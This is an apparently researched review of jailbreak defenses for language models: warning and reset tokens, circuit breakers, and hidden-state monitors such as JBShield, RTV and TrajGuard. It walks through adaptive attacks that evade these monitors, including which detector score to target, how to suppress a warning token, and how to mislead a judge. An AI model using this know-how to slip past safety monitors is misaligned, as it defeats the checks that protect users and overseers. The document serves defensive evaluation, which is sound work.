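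To explain why an attack failed or succeeded, the researchers would need to record the candidates at each step, their tag probabilities, and which ones the filter discarded, because they couldn't tell from the final score.

| Final answer | Record of the candidates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The harmful text had a low tag probability | The model didn't associate this kind of harm with the tag |
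| Harmful | Every candidate had a high tag probability | The ranking had nothing safe to choose |
| Harmless | Harmful candidates appeared, and the filter removed them | The defense worked on this request |
| Harmless | No harmful candidate ever appeared | The attack was too weak to test the filter |

The two kinds of successful attack need different fixes. If every candidate is risky, the operator could add an absolute cutoff and return a refusal, though this would increase over-refusal. A cutoff wouldn't help when harmful text gets a low tag probability; fixing that would require better training data. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to cite a failed attack as evidence of safety, because an attack that fails when the model never generates harmful text doesn't show that SafeBeam works.

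The researchers would have to repeat the harmless requests under the same settings, and again after any repair. They should also let some answers run past 256 tokens, because the tag signal may fade in long untagged answers. The differences between candidates could then become too small for the filter to rank reliably, and a short test would miss that problem.

Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues report an attack of this kind. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) edited the internal values of several released models to suppress refusals, and found that models trained with both tags and refusals were the most robust. The study didn't use SafeBeam or target the tag. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle to a better test, since the models are small and Sam and colleagues ran their evaluations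 on a single GPU.

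## Stopping the output when a warning token appears

SafeBeam can only choose among the candidates it has, so if all of them are harmful, it returns a harmful one. An output short-circuit avoids this by ending the answer. A program watches a special token τ and stops the model at the first position t where

$$p(\tau \mid x, y_{<t}) > T$$

Here x is the request, y_{<t} is the answer so far, and T is a threshold that the operator sets. The user usually gets a stock refusal instead of the answer.

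A simpler rule stops the output only when the model produces the warning token, which can give very different results from a probability threshold. If the token has a probability of 0.002 at every position, it will appear in about 18% of 100-token answers under sampling and never under greedy decoding. A threshold of 0.001 would stop all of these answers at the first token.

Low thresholds also cause false alarms, which add up over a long answer. If each token of harmless text had an independent 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold, the program would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

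### Refusal tokens mark what the model is about to do

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin every answer with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. Before the model writes anything, a program checks the probability of the refusal token and inserts it if the probability is above a threshold T. The model has learned to refuse after that token, so an operator can lower T to get more refusals without retraining the model.

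They tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Safety was only one of five reasons for refusing; others included incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer. Setting T to 0.1 raised the refusal rate from 99.5% to 100% on the safety requests and from 13.3% to 22.8% on the requests that the model should answer. That is a large increase in wrong refusals for a gain of half a percentage point on the safety requests, although refusals in the other categories also rose, as intended.

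The model's response doesn't always match the token it produces. In a test without a threshold, the model answered in 29 of the 1,048 cases where it had produced the refusal token, often after a disclaimer. It refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the other token.

A more serious weakness against jailbreaks is that the model chooses the token from the request alone, before it has written an answer to check. An attacker who disguises the request well enough will make the model choose the wrong token. Jain and colleagues assumed that users were not malicious and pointed out that someone could optimize a prompt against the token or try to insert the answering token directly.

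### Red flag tokens mark harmful text

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to produce a "red flag" token whenever the text they are writing is harmful. The token can appear anywhere in the answer, so it may still work when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing. Because the model acts as its own detector, the detector has all the model's abilities. For example, if an attacker asks for the answer in a rare language, the model should understand what it wrote, while a small separate classifier may not.

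For each harmful request x̂ and harmful answer ŷ in the training data, a program picks a random position i, usually near the start of the answer, and inserts the flag there. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{1}\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} + \alpha_{2}D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_{3}D_{\text{harmless}}$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log \pi_\theta(\text{flag}\mid \hat{x},\hat{y}_{<j})$$

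$$D_{\text{after}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_{\ge i}\mid \hat{x},\hat{y}_{<i},\text{flag})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_{\ge i}\mid \hat{x},\hat{y}_{<i})\big)$$

$$D_{\text{harmless}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and D_KL measures how far two probability distributions differ.

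- L_flag raises the flag's probability at every position from k to i. A position where the flag has a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one where it has 50% adds only 0.7. For two of the three models, k was 16, so training didn't ask for a flag in the first few words.
- D_after keeps the rest of the answer the same as if there had been no flag.
- D_harmless keeps the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. It had the largest weight, 8, compared with 3 for L_flag and 1 for D_after.

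This loss does not train the model to refuse. After producing the warning token, the model will continue the harmful answer, so the protection comes entirely from the program that stops the output.

In the tests, a program checked whether the flag's probability passed a threshold, instead of waiting for the model to produce the flag. The threshold was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for a Mistral model. These thresholds are low, so an attacker would have to keep the flag very improbable throughout the answer.

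### Tests of the red flag

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the three models on 159 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Access | Objective | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Can write the start of the model's answer | Have the model continue an affirmative opening | One opening per request |
| Sampling | Can send requests | Get a harmful answer by asking again | Up to 16 answers |
| Continuous | Weights | Make an affirmative answer likely | 70 steps on 10 artificial input vectors |
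| Refusal ablation | Internal values | Remove the direction associated with refusing | One direction, at every layer |

The defense succeeded if the model refused or the flag's probability crossed the threshold, so a successful attack had to avoid both. (The paper's definition of a successful attack joins these conditions with "or", presumably by mistake, since that would count a refusal without a flag as a success for the attacker.) Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that the flag reliably detects harm under all four attacks.

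None of the four attacks targeted the flag. The continuous attack comes closest to a serious test because it adjusts vectors given to the model in place of words, so it can follow the gradient smoothly, as an attack on an image can. It could also move the vectors without limit. But its stated target was an affirmative answer, with no term for keeping the flag's probability low, so it was a generic attack with white-box access. Adding that term would have been a small change, since the flag's probability also varies smoothly with the vectors.

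The models had also already learned to flag text produced under the ablation attack, because the harmful answers in their training data came from models whose refusal direction had been removed in the same way. The test requests were different from those in training, but the attack was the same. The 2019 guidelines recommend testing with attacks that played no part in training.

Sampling is a realistic attack, but the test seems to have ended too soon. As described, it stopped at the first answer that a classifier judged harmful. If the program flagged that answer, the test counted it as a success for the defense, but a real attacker would have asked again. Suppose the program has a 90% chance of flagging each harmful answer, independently of the others. An attacker who gets 16 harmful answers then has about an 81% chance that at least one goes unflagged.

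The first version of the paper left out GCG because GCG could not break the base model, but that failure is a reason to find a stronger attack.

A later, retitled version adds tests against PAIR and GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the flag was robust to PAIR but did not defend very well against GCG, although the models were still considerably more robust than without it. They acknowledge that GCG circumvented the association between harmful text and the flag. They describe GCG in its usual form, so this too appears to have been a generic attack. This makes the result more worrying, because an attacker with the weights may not need to know about the flag to get around it.

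They also considered customers who fine-tune a model through a provider's service, where about 100 harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. The provider can store the flag training as a small set of weight changes and add them back after fine-tuning, which recovered much of the lost safety on Llama. When a model had been fine-tuned on school mathematics, adding the changes left its accuracy about the same (62.2%, compared with 61.0% without them), while adding them twice gave 59.4%. Stronger protection against harmful fine-tuning still made the model somewhat less useful.

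### Training against an attack on the token

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the kind of attack objective that the red flag tests lack, but uses it for training. The model writes its whole answer and then one more token, "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the user gets a stock refusal. During training, an attack altered the numerical representation of each harmful request to make the model likely to answer affirmatively and then write "safe". The model then learned to label the successful jailbreaks "harm".

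The tests of STShield were less demanding. The STShield paper describes five of the attacks as adaptive, but these were existing methods, including PAIR, that were not designed for STShield. The defense was trained against an informed attack, but a weak version with at most eight steps per request. That training doesn't replace testing against a strong informed attack, as the ten-step test of Pang and colleagues' image defense showed.

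*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) proposes a newer stopping rule, SENTINEL, which checks the text every N tokens and replaces the rest with a refusal if it finds harmful intent. The paper tests it against seven existing attacks, including GCG and PAIR, but again not against an attacker who knows the defense. SENTINEL makes at most m checks, so an answer that turned harmful only after N × m tokens would get past it.

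### A reset token under an informed attack

The best evidence on attacking a warning token comes from a related defense. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset token when an answer has become unsafe. The program then discards the answer so far, and the model writes a new one.

The attacker had the model's weights and full knowledge of the reset token, but could not type the token into a request or change its probability directly. The attack added a penalty to GCG's objective at every position where the reset token's probability exceeded about 0.7%. As the model's harmful answers grew longer, the attack extended its target to cover them. It could use up to an hour on a high-end GPU for each request, about four times the usual compute for GCG. This meets the 2018 definition of an adaptive attack.

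For comparison, they ran prefilling, GCG and AutoDAN, which rewrites handmade jailbreaks to make a harmful answer more likely. These are the ASRs:

| Model | Prefilling | AutoDAN | GCG | Attack on the reset token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary safety training | 50.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B with reset token | 11.6% | 60.0% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 85.0% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 73.0% |
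| Llama 3 8B with reset token | 2.6% | 37.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% |

Compared with plain GCG, the informed attack succeeded on nine more of the 200 requests for Llama and nine fewer for Gemma. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the informed attack did suppress the token, reducing the share of answers that were reset from 69.0% to 36.5% for Llama and from 53.0% to 34.5% for Gemma.

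One explanation is that the attacker's two goals conflict, as they might for SafeBeam, because a request that prevents the warning token also tends to prevent the harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that the attack is hard to optimize because it has to suppress the token at every position.

The other explanation is that the search was too weak. AutoDAN doesn't account for the reset token, yet it succeeded about twice as often as the attack designed to suppress it. An attacker who knows about the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the informed attack can't be close to the best possible one. Zhang and colleagues added the reset penalty only to GCG, and adding it to AutoDAN would have been the obvious next test. An attacker can choose AutoDAN, so the ASR achievable against the reset token is at least the measured 60% for Gemma and 37% for Llama.

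The reset token still helped against every attack, and the improvement was large. It also helped against repeated requests without a jailbreak. In ten tries, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of harmful prompts with the token and 66% without it. For Gemma, the rates were 39% with the token and more than 80% without it. But Zhang and colleagues say that none of their models has adequate protection against jailbreaks.

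### Does it matter that the provider holds the token?

Xhonneux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic for their defense because the provider runs the model, watches for the flag and removes it from the output. Someone who has the weights can read a harmful answer with or without the flag, so they don't need to defeat it.

This is a good reason not to claim protection for downloaded models, but a weaker reason to dismiss white-box tests, because an attacker can use the weights to develop a jailbreak and then send it to the provider's service. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for the reset token. Companies release open models and presumably use versions of them in their own products, so what an attacker learns from an open model may also work on the product.

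How well this would work against a red flag depends on what the provider has released. If the flagged model is private but its base model is public, an attacker can follow the published method to train a similar flagged model. The copy won't match exactly, and the attacker won't know the threshold, so some jailbreaks that work on the copy will fail on the real service. Researchers could measure how many fail by training two flagged models separately from the same base, attacking one, and trying the successful requests on the other.

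The continuous attack is unrealistic because a user can't send artificial vectors through a chat window, but that makes it useful as an upper bound. If it failed even with the flag in its objective, and a check showed that the search was working, attackers limited to ordinary text would probably struggle too.

The provider also has to keep the flag hidden. Xhonneux and colleagues consider users who can see the model's scores for ordinary tokens. If a service displayed the probabilities of all tokens except the flag, they would add up to slightly less than one, and the difference would reveal the flag's probability. Rescaling the displayed probabilities to add up to one would prevent this.

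### Counting answers that the program cuts off

On a harmful request, it makes sense to count a short-circuit as a successful defense. But the same program needs to run on harmless requests, and its interventions there have to count as over-refusal. Suppose a test gave these results:

| Outcome | 100 harmful requests | 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 70 | 3 |
| The program cuts off the answer | 25 | 12 |
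| The user gets a full answer | 5 | 85 |

The attack success rate is at most 5%. A paper that counted only the refusals in the model's own text would report 3% over-refusal, but users would get no answer to 15% of their harmless requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues used 159 harmless prompts, of which only 40 resembled HarmBench requests. Even if none of those 40 had triggered the flag, the false alarm rate on similar prompts could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Their other checks of usefulness, MMLU and ARC, are multiple-choice tests, so they provide little evidence of how often the flag would interrupt a long answer.

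The reset token can often fire when it isn't needed. On harmful prompts with no jailbreak, Gemma reset 60.6% of the time and Llama 49.9%, although comparable models without the token gave unsafe answers only 10.8% and 5.2% of the time, so many of the resets must have followed a safe opening. A false alarm does little harm here because the model just starts again, and both models almost never reset on ordinary tasks. A short-circuit would instead leave the user without an answer after each false alarm on a harmless request.

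Sam and colleagues use a better scoring method, which counts answers stopped by the harm tag separately. A judge sorts the other answers to harmless requests into four groups: helpful, unhelpful but compliant, partly refused and fully refused. Sam and colleagues note that an operator could replace the stopped answers with a stock refusal. If researchers did this before grading, the judge would count those answers as full refusals. The total number of refusals would be right, but a developer couldn't tell whether to retrain the model to refuse less or fix the tag. If the judge saw only the unfinished text, it might rate a cut-off answer as helpful because the first few sentences were good.

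The unfinished text also matters on harmful requests, because many chatbots show the answer as the model writes it and the user may read something dangerous before the output stops. STShield avoids this only if the service holds back the whole answer until the final token. Holding text back causes a delay. With the reset token, users waited an average of one second longer for the first useful word on harmful prompts. If a service shows text immediately, the judge should grade everything shown before the cut-off.

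## Circuit breakers and monitors of hidden states

A warning token reduces the model's computation about an answer to a single probability. To produce it, the model passes the text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each of which represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called its hidden state. Circuit breakers and monitors work on hidden states directly, so they do the job of a short-circuit without a special token. Circuit breakers alter the hidden states so that the model can't continue a harmful answer, while monitors read them and intervene when they look dangerous.

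### Training a model to lose the thread

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of refusal training, which mostly teaches a model to begin its response with a refusal. A jailbreak that gets past the opening can still get the rest of the response. Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG, an attack that exploits this weakness.

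Their method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. On harmful text x_s, training pushes the second copy's hidden states away from the original's. On harmless text x_r, it keeps them the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{r} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{s} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{r}$$

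Here h is the hidden state, t the current training step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, where the first loss reaches zero. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss, which targets harmful text, and ends with equal weight on both losses. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

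Most of the harmful examples contained only the answer, not the request, because a request might have triggered the model's ordinary refusal. The harmless examples included conversations, as well as questions that sound dangerous but aren't. After this training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to drift into nonsense. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer, its hidden states turned away from their usual direction before it generated any text.

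They called the method "attack-agnostic", since the hidden states behind a harmful answer should be much the same whichever jailbreak led to it. These were the original attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
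| Artificial input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%, but refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The models therefore lost more usefulness than the ability scores alone suggest.

The attacks varied, and several had full access to the defended model, but none used an objective that accounted for the circuit breakers. The attack with artificial vectors used the same objective as GCG.

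Zou and colleagues also tested a plain short-circuit, in which a small classifier trained on the hidden states of one layer stopped the answer as soon as it flagged any token. On five of the tests, the better of two classifiers cut the average ASR from 80.6% to 14.3% for Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% for Llama, not far behind circuit breakers. They stated that the attackers in this test didn't know about the classifier and hadn't optimized against it.

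### The re-test

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran the attack with artificial vectors. They were suspicious because the original attack had succeeded on only 15.7% and 9.6% of requests. An attacker who can move the input vectors without limit should nearly always succeed, as in the third of the 2018 warning signs for images.

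They made three changes:

| Attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New step rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler strengthened the first test's attack with three ordinary changes. The original search depended heavily on a well-chosen step size, so they switched to a rule that was less sensitive to it. The search had also started from a meaningless string, which the models tended to repeat after producing the affirmative opening. They fixed this by starting from meaningful text. Finally, they collected an answer after every five steps and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

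The last change gives the attacker more tries, so the middle row is the fairer comparison with the original. In that row, the success rate was three to six times higher without using more resources. A hand check of 20 answers that the judge had marked harmful found one mistake, and other answers to the same request were harmful.

None of the three changes targets the circuit breakers' mechanism, so by the 2018 definition this was still a generic attack, run more carefully. An attacker needed no special insight to defeat the defense. The attack's success refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to this kind of attack. But the same attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and an earlier Mistral model, so its results can't establish whether circuit breakers are better or worse than ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers did make GCG and PAIR much less successful,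 although a 2025 attack that used ordinary text and a better objective succeeded on half of the requests.

Schwinn and Geisler credit the original team with releasing its code and models and helping with the re-test. Without this, they could hardly have checked the defense so quickly.

### JBShield and its two scores

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor that reads the hidden state at the last token of the request. It checks for two "concepts", each a direction in the space of hidden states. The toxic concept separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the jailbreak concept separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests asked plainly. To find each direction, they took the differences between 30 pairs of examples and kept the direction that explained most of the differences.

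JBShield flags a request x only when both scores reach their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{toxic}}(x) \ge T_{\text{toxic}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) \ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Requiring both scores to be high makes sense for ordinary traffic. A plainly worded harmful request has a high toxic score but not a high jailbreak score, and the model should refuse it without JBShield's help. A harmless request in a jailbreak's wording should have a high jailbreak score only. When JBShield flags a request, it strengthens the toxic concept in the hidden states and weakens the jailbreak concept so that the model itself refuses. JBShield reduced the average ASR from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five models.

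Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also reported an adaptive test. They modified GCG and two other attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and made 50 jailbreaks per model with each. None of the three attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B, but the GCG version succeeded 14% of the time on Mistral 7B and the AutoDAN version 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B. The paper's text gives the AutoDAN average as 0.4%, but the five figures in its table average 3.6%. The paper describes the attack objective in one sentence, without a formula or weights, so a reader can't tell how strongly the attacks targeted either concept.

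### The re-evaluation in 2026

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) attacked JBShield on Llama 3 8B, the model with the perfect score. The attacker had the model's weights and JBShield's directions and thresholds, but could only add a suffix to the request and had at most 600 steps to search for one. Generic GCG failed to produce suffixes that evaded the detector. Derya and Sunar then tried three other objectives, each on 100 HarmBench requests.

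The first attack was designed only to stop the model from refusing, not to evade the detector. It moved the model's hidden state along a direction known to control refusal. This produced 98 suffixes, but JBShield caught nearly all of them, and the attack success rate was 6.1%.

The second attack targeted only the detector's scores, and the result depended heavily on how it weighted them. Lowering the jailbreak score alone took a few steps and always escaped detection, but the model never gave a harmful answer. Lowering both scores with equal weight gave an ASR of 13% to 14%, and lowering the toxic score alone gave 50%. Someone who had tried only equal weights might have concluded that JBShield held up fairly well against an informed attacker.

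The third objective, JB-GCG, combined lowering the toxic score with preventing refusal. Its ASR was 53.4% in the best setting and averaged 46.2% over five settings. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high. The attack still worked when Derya and Sunar reran it on versions calibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, with ASRs from 43.6% to 64.1%.

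These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no suffix. JB-GCG's best run found suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests, and the attack on the toxic score alone found them for 94. At those percentages, each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so adding the refusal term made no difference to the total. Targeting the right one of the detector's two scores was the important step.

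With JBShield's changes to the hidden states switched on, JB-GCG's ASR was between 23.5% and 30.7%. These rates may make the defense look stronger than it is. Derya and Sunar let it weaken the jailbreak concept whenever the score for that concept alone was high, but the original paper activates the changes only after the detector has flagged the request. On that reading, a suffix that evaded the detector would not have triggered the changes at all.

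### The rebuilt defense

Derya and Sunar noticed that JB-GCG's prompts left the hidden states in an unusual place, between those of harmless and plainly harmful requests. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for requests that resemble neither group. It measures how well the hidden state lines up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f(x). It then computes

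$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{+}(x),\, d_{-}(x)\big), \qquad d_{\pm}(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_{\pm})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\pm}^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_{\pm})}$$

where μ₊ and Σ₊ are the average and spread of f for harmless requests, and μ₋ and Σ₋ are those for harmful ones. Dividing by the spread means that a deviation counts for more where the group normally varies little. RTV flags a request when M(x) exceeds a threshold, set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless and harmful requests. A plain harmful request passes, as with JBShield, and the model has to refuse it.

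RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts, and 133 when set to flag only 1% of ordinary requests. But those prompts were optimized against JBShield, so they were a static attack set for RTV.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about the defense, including the averages, the spreads and the threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 53.4% for JB-GCG against JBShield. Derya and Sunar report that the attacker needed 13 times as many search steps as JB-GCG. Much of the increase comes from failed searches that ran to the limit. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, compared with about 40 for JB-GCG.

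There are good reasons to doubt the 7%. To evade RTV, the attack added this term to the quantity it was minimizing:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d_{+}(x)^{2}+\epsilon}$$

Derya and Sunar describe the term as pulling the request toward the harmless group, but the printed version pushes it away, because the fraction shrinks as the distance d₊ grows. This could be a misprint, since signs elsewhere in the paper also disagree with the text, and the attacks they describe still worked. But of the five values of λ tried in a pilot, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hindered the attack.

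They explain the low figure by saying that preventing a refusal and looking harmless require opposite changes to the hidden state. This is hard to accept because their plots show that JB-GCG had prevented refusals by moving the hidden states away from the harmful group and part of the way to the harmless one.

Older attacks may already succeed more than 7% of the time. RTV caught 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, fewer than JBShield did. On the same model without a defense, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues measured success rates of 62% for AutoDAN and 30% for PAIR. If RTV misses successful and unsuccessful prompts equally often, about 17% of AutoDAN attempts and 13% of PAIR attempts would get through. An informed attacker can use these older attacks too, so RTV needs a stronger test before anyone can call it robust. All the results come from one model.

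### Four more detectors

JBShield's failure was not a special case. In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four other detectors that read a model's internal values. For each, they added a term to GCG's objective that lowered the detector's own score. They set every detector to flag about 5% of harmless requests. These are the results on Llama 2-7B:

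| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary GCG prompts caught | Prompts from the informed attack caught | Estimated success of the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction, at several layers | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | Whether one layer's hidden state lies inside a "safe" region | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | The last layer's hidden states | 38% | 28% | 48% |

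The last column averages 60%. On Vicuna-7B, the informed attacks escaped all four detectors every time, and the average was 88%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimated the Llama figures by multiplying the jailbreak rate by the share of prompts that escaped detection. This assumes the two are independent, and would overstate success if prompts that evade the detector tend to produce weaker jailbreaks. The assumption doesn't affect the Vicuna figures because the detectors caught none of those prompts.

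They conclude that a detector tied to one layer or a fixed set of features is brittle, because an attacker can make that layer look normal and leave the harmful signal elsewhere. SaP and HSF fit this account well. HiddenDetect fits it less well, since it reads several layers and the attack covered them all. All four use a smooth score that an attacker with the weights can lower by following its gradient, so adding layers may not help much if the score stays easy to optimize.

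Their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), sorts 1,600 stored examples at every layer by their distance from the new request and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. It flags requests whose ranks change in an unusual pattern across the layers. Because ranks change in jumps, they give an attacker no useful gradient, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked MTK using smooth objectives based on the distances instead. The estimated success of these attacks never exceeded 19% on Llama 2.

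A strong defense would produce a low figure, but so would shattered gradients or an imperfect stand-in for the detector. The results give some reason to suspect the stand-in. With the objective the paper considers strongest, giving more weight to evasion did not steadily reduce detection, which moved between 71% and 95% with no clear trend. A gradient-free attack on the complete detector would help show whether the defense is strong or the gradient-based attack was weak. The paper acknowledges that later attacks may succeed.

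### Monitoring the answer as it grows

JBShield, RTV and MTK check the request before the model answers. TrajGuard, the 2026 defense whose inventors found that answers reveal more than requests, reads hidden states during decoding. Liu and colleagues monitor eight layers and measure whether each new token's hidden state is closer to those of harmless or harmful instructions. They smooth this score over recent tokens. If it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, decoding pauses while a judge, by default the same language model, classifies the text so far as safe or unsafe. If the text is unsafe, the answer ends; otherwise, the score resets and the answer continues.

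TrajGuard cut the average attack success rate across the twelve attacks from 52–75% to 2–10% on four models. Most interceptions came after 18 to 33 tokens, though one role-play attack took about 86. Without the judge, TrajGuard wrongly stopped 18.4% more harmless requests than the undefended model refused, compared with 1.0% more with it.

All twelve attacks predate TrajGuard, and none was designed to keep TrajGuard's score low or mislead its judge. Liu and colleagues call the threat model "graybox" and concede that an attacker with full access could in theory steer the hidden states to evade the monitor, but they do not test that attack.

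Like JBShield, TrajGuard acts only when two conditions hold, so an attacker who knows the defense can choose the easier one to defeat. They could keep the smoothed score from staying above the threshold for three tokens, or let it trigger the alarm and then get the judge to classify the text as safe. The second route needs no access to hidden states. This is an inference from the published design, and the judge may be harder to fool than this suggests because it is instructed to ignore commands in the text it reviews. A test would still have to cover both routes.

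### Do these attacks matter for closed systems?

Defenders can reply, as with the red flag token, that outsiders have no access to a closed model's internal values. Zou and colleagues called the attack with artificial vectors "unrealistically strong" when they first reported it. Schwinn and Geisler agree about proprietary systems. They consider the attack relevant mostly to open models, or as a check on whether a robustness claim is plausible.

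The reply is persuasive for artificial vectors, but it doesn't justify the original claim about circuit breakers, because Zou and colleagues' evidence included attacks on input vectors and hidden states as stand-ins for the worst case. They also released the models. Circuit breakers are part of a model's weights, so an attacker who feeds vectors into a downloaded copy is attacking the defense as it is used.

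The reply is weaker for JBShield and similar monitors. A JB-GCG suffix is ordinary text, so one found on an attacker's copy might also work on a company's private version. Derya and Sunar ran a new search against each recalibrated version of JBShield, so their results don't show how often a suffix would transfer.

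## How much attack success rises when the attacker adapts

The attacks on JBShield and similar monitors needed the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues, however, used gradients against only one of the twelve defenses they attacked, and another method did slightly better against that one. They released the study in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

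Ten of the twelve defenses protect AI agents and other applications against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The other two, RPO and circuit breakers, protect against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses into four groups: extra wording in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret.

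They used four kinds of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defense.

- The gradient attack was GCG, which they ran only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training wrote a prompt, saw the reply and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions per request and learned from the prompts that scored well.
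- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using the target's replies and a second model's scores. It could send up to 800 queries per test case.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The study defines three levels of attacker access: the full model, its output probabilities, or only the text it generates. Against the filters, the search attack also had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outside attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues set no limit, in principle, on the attacker's computing power.

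| Defense | What it does | ASR in a weaker test | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Scramble internal states on harmful text | 3.8% to 9.8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Near zero | 100% |
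| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters with a small classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters with a small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters with a small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters with a commercial Google service | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
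| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 23% | 76% without knowledge of the design, 95% with it |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from one running on Llama 3.3 70B. For these seven defenses, the weaker test is the single fixed attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as e-mail and Slack. For circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel, the results of the weaker test come from the defenses' developers.

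Nasr and colleagues emphasize that most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but several already did badly against the fixed attack. It succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini with no defense, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard, which was enough to show, without an adaptive attack, that these two filters barely helped in this setting.

PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% with no defense to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

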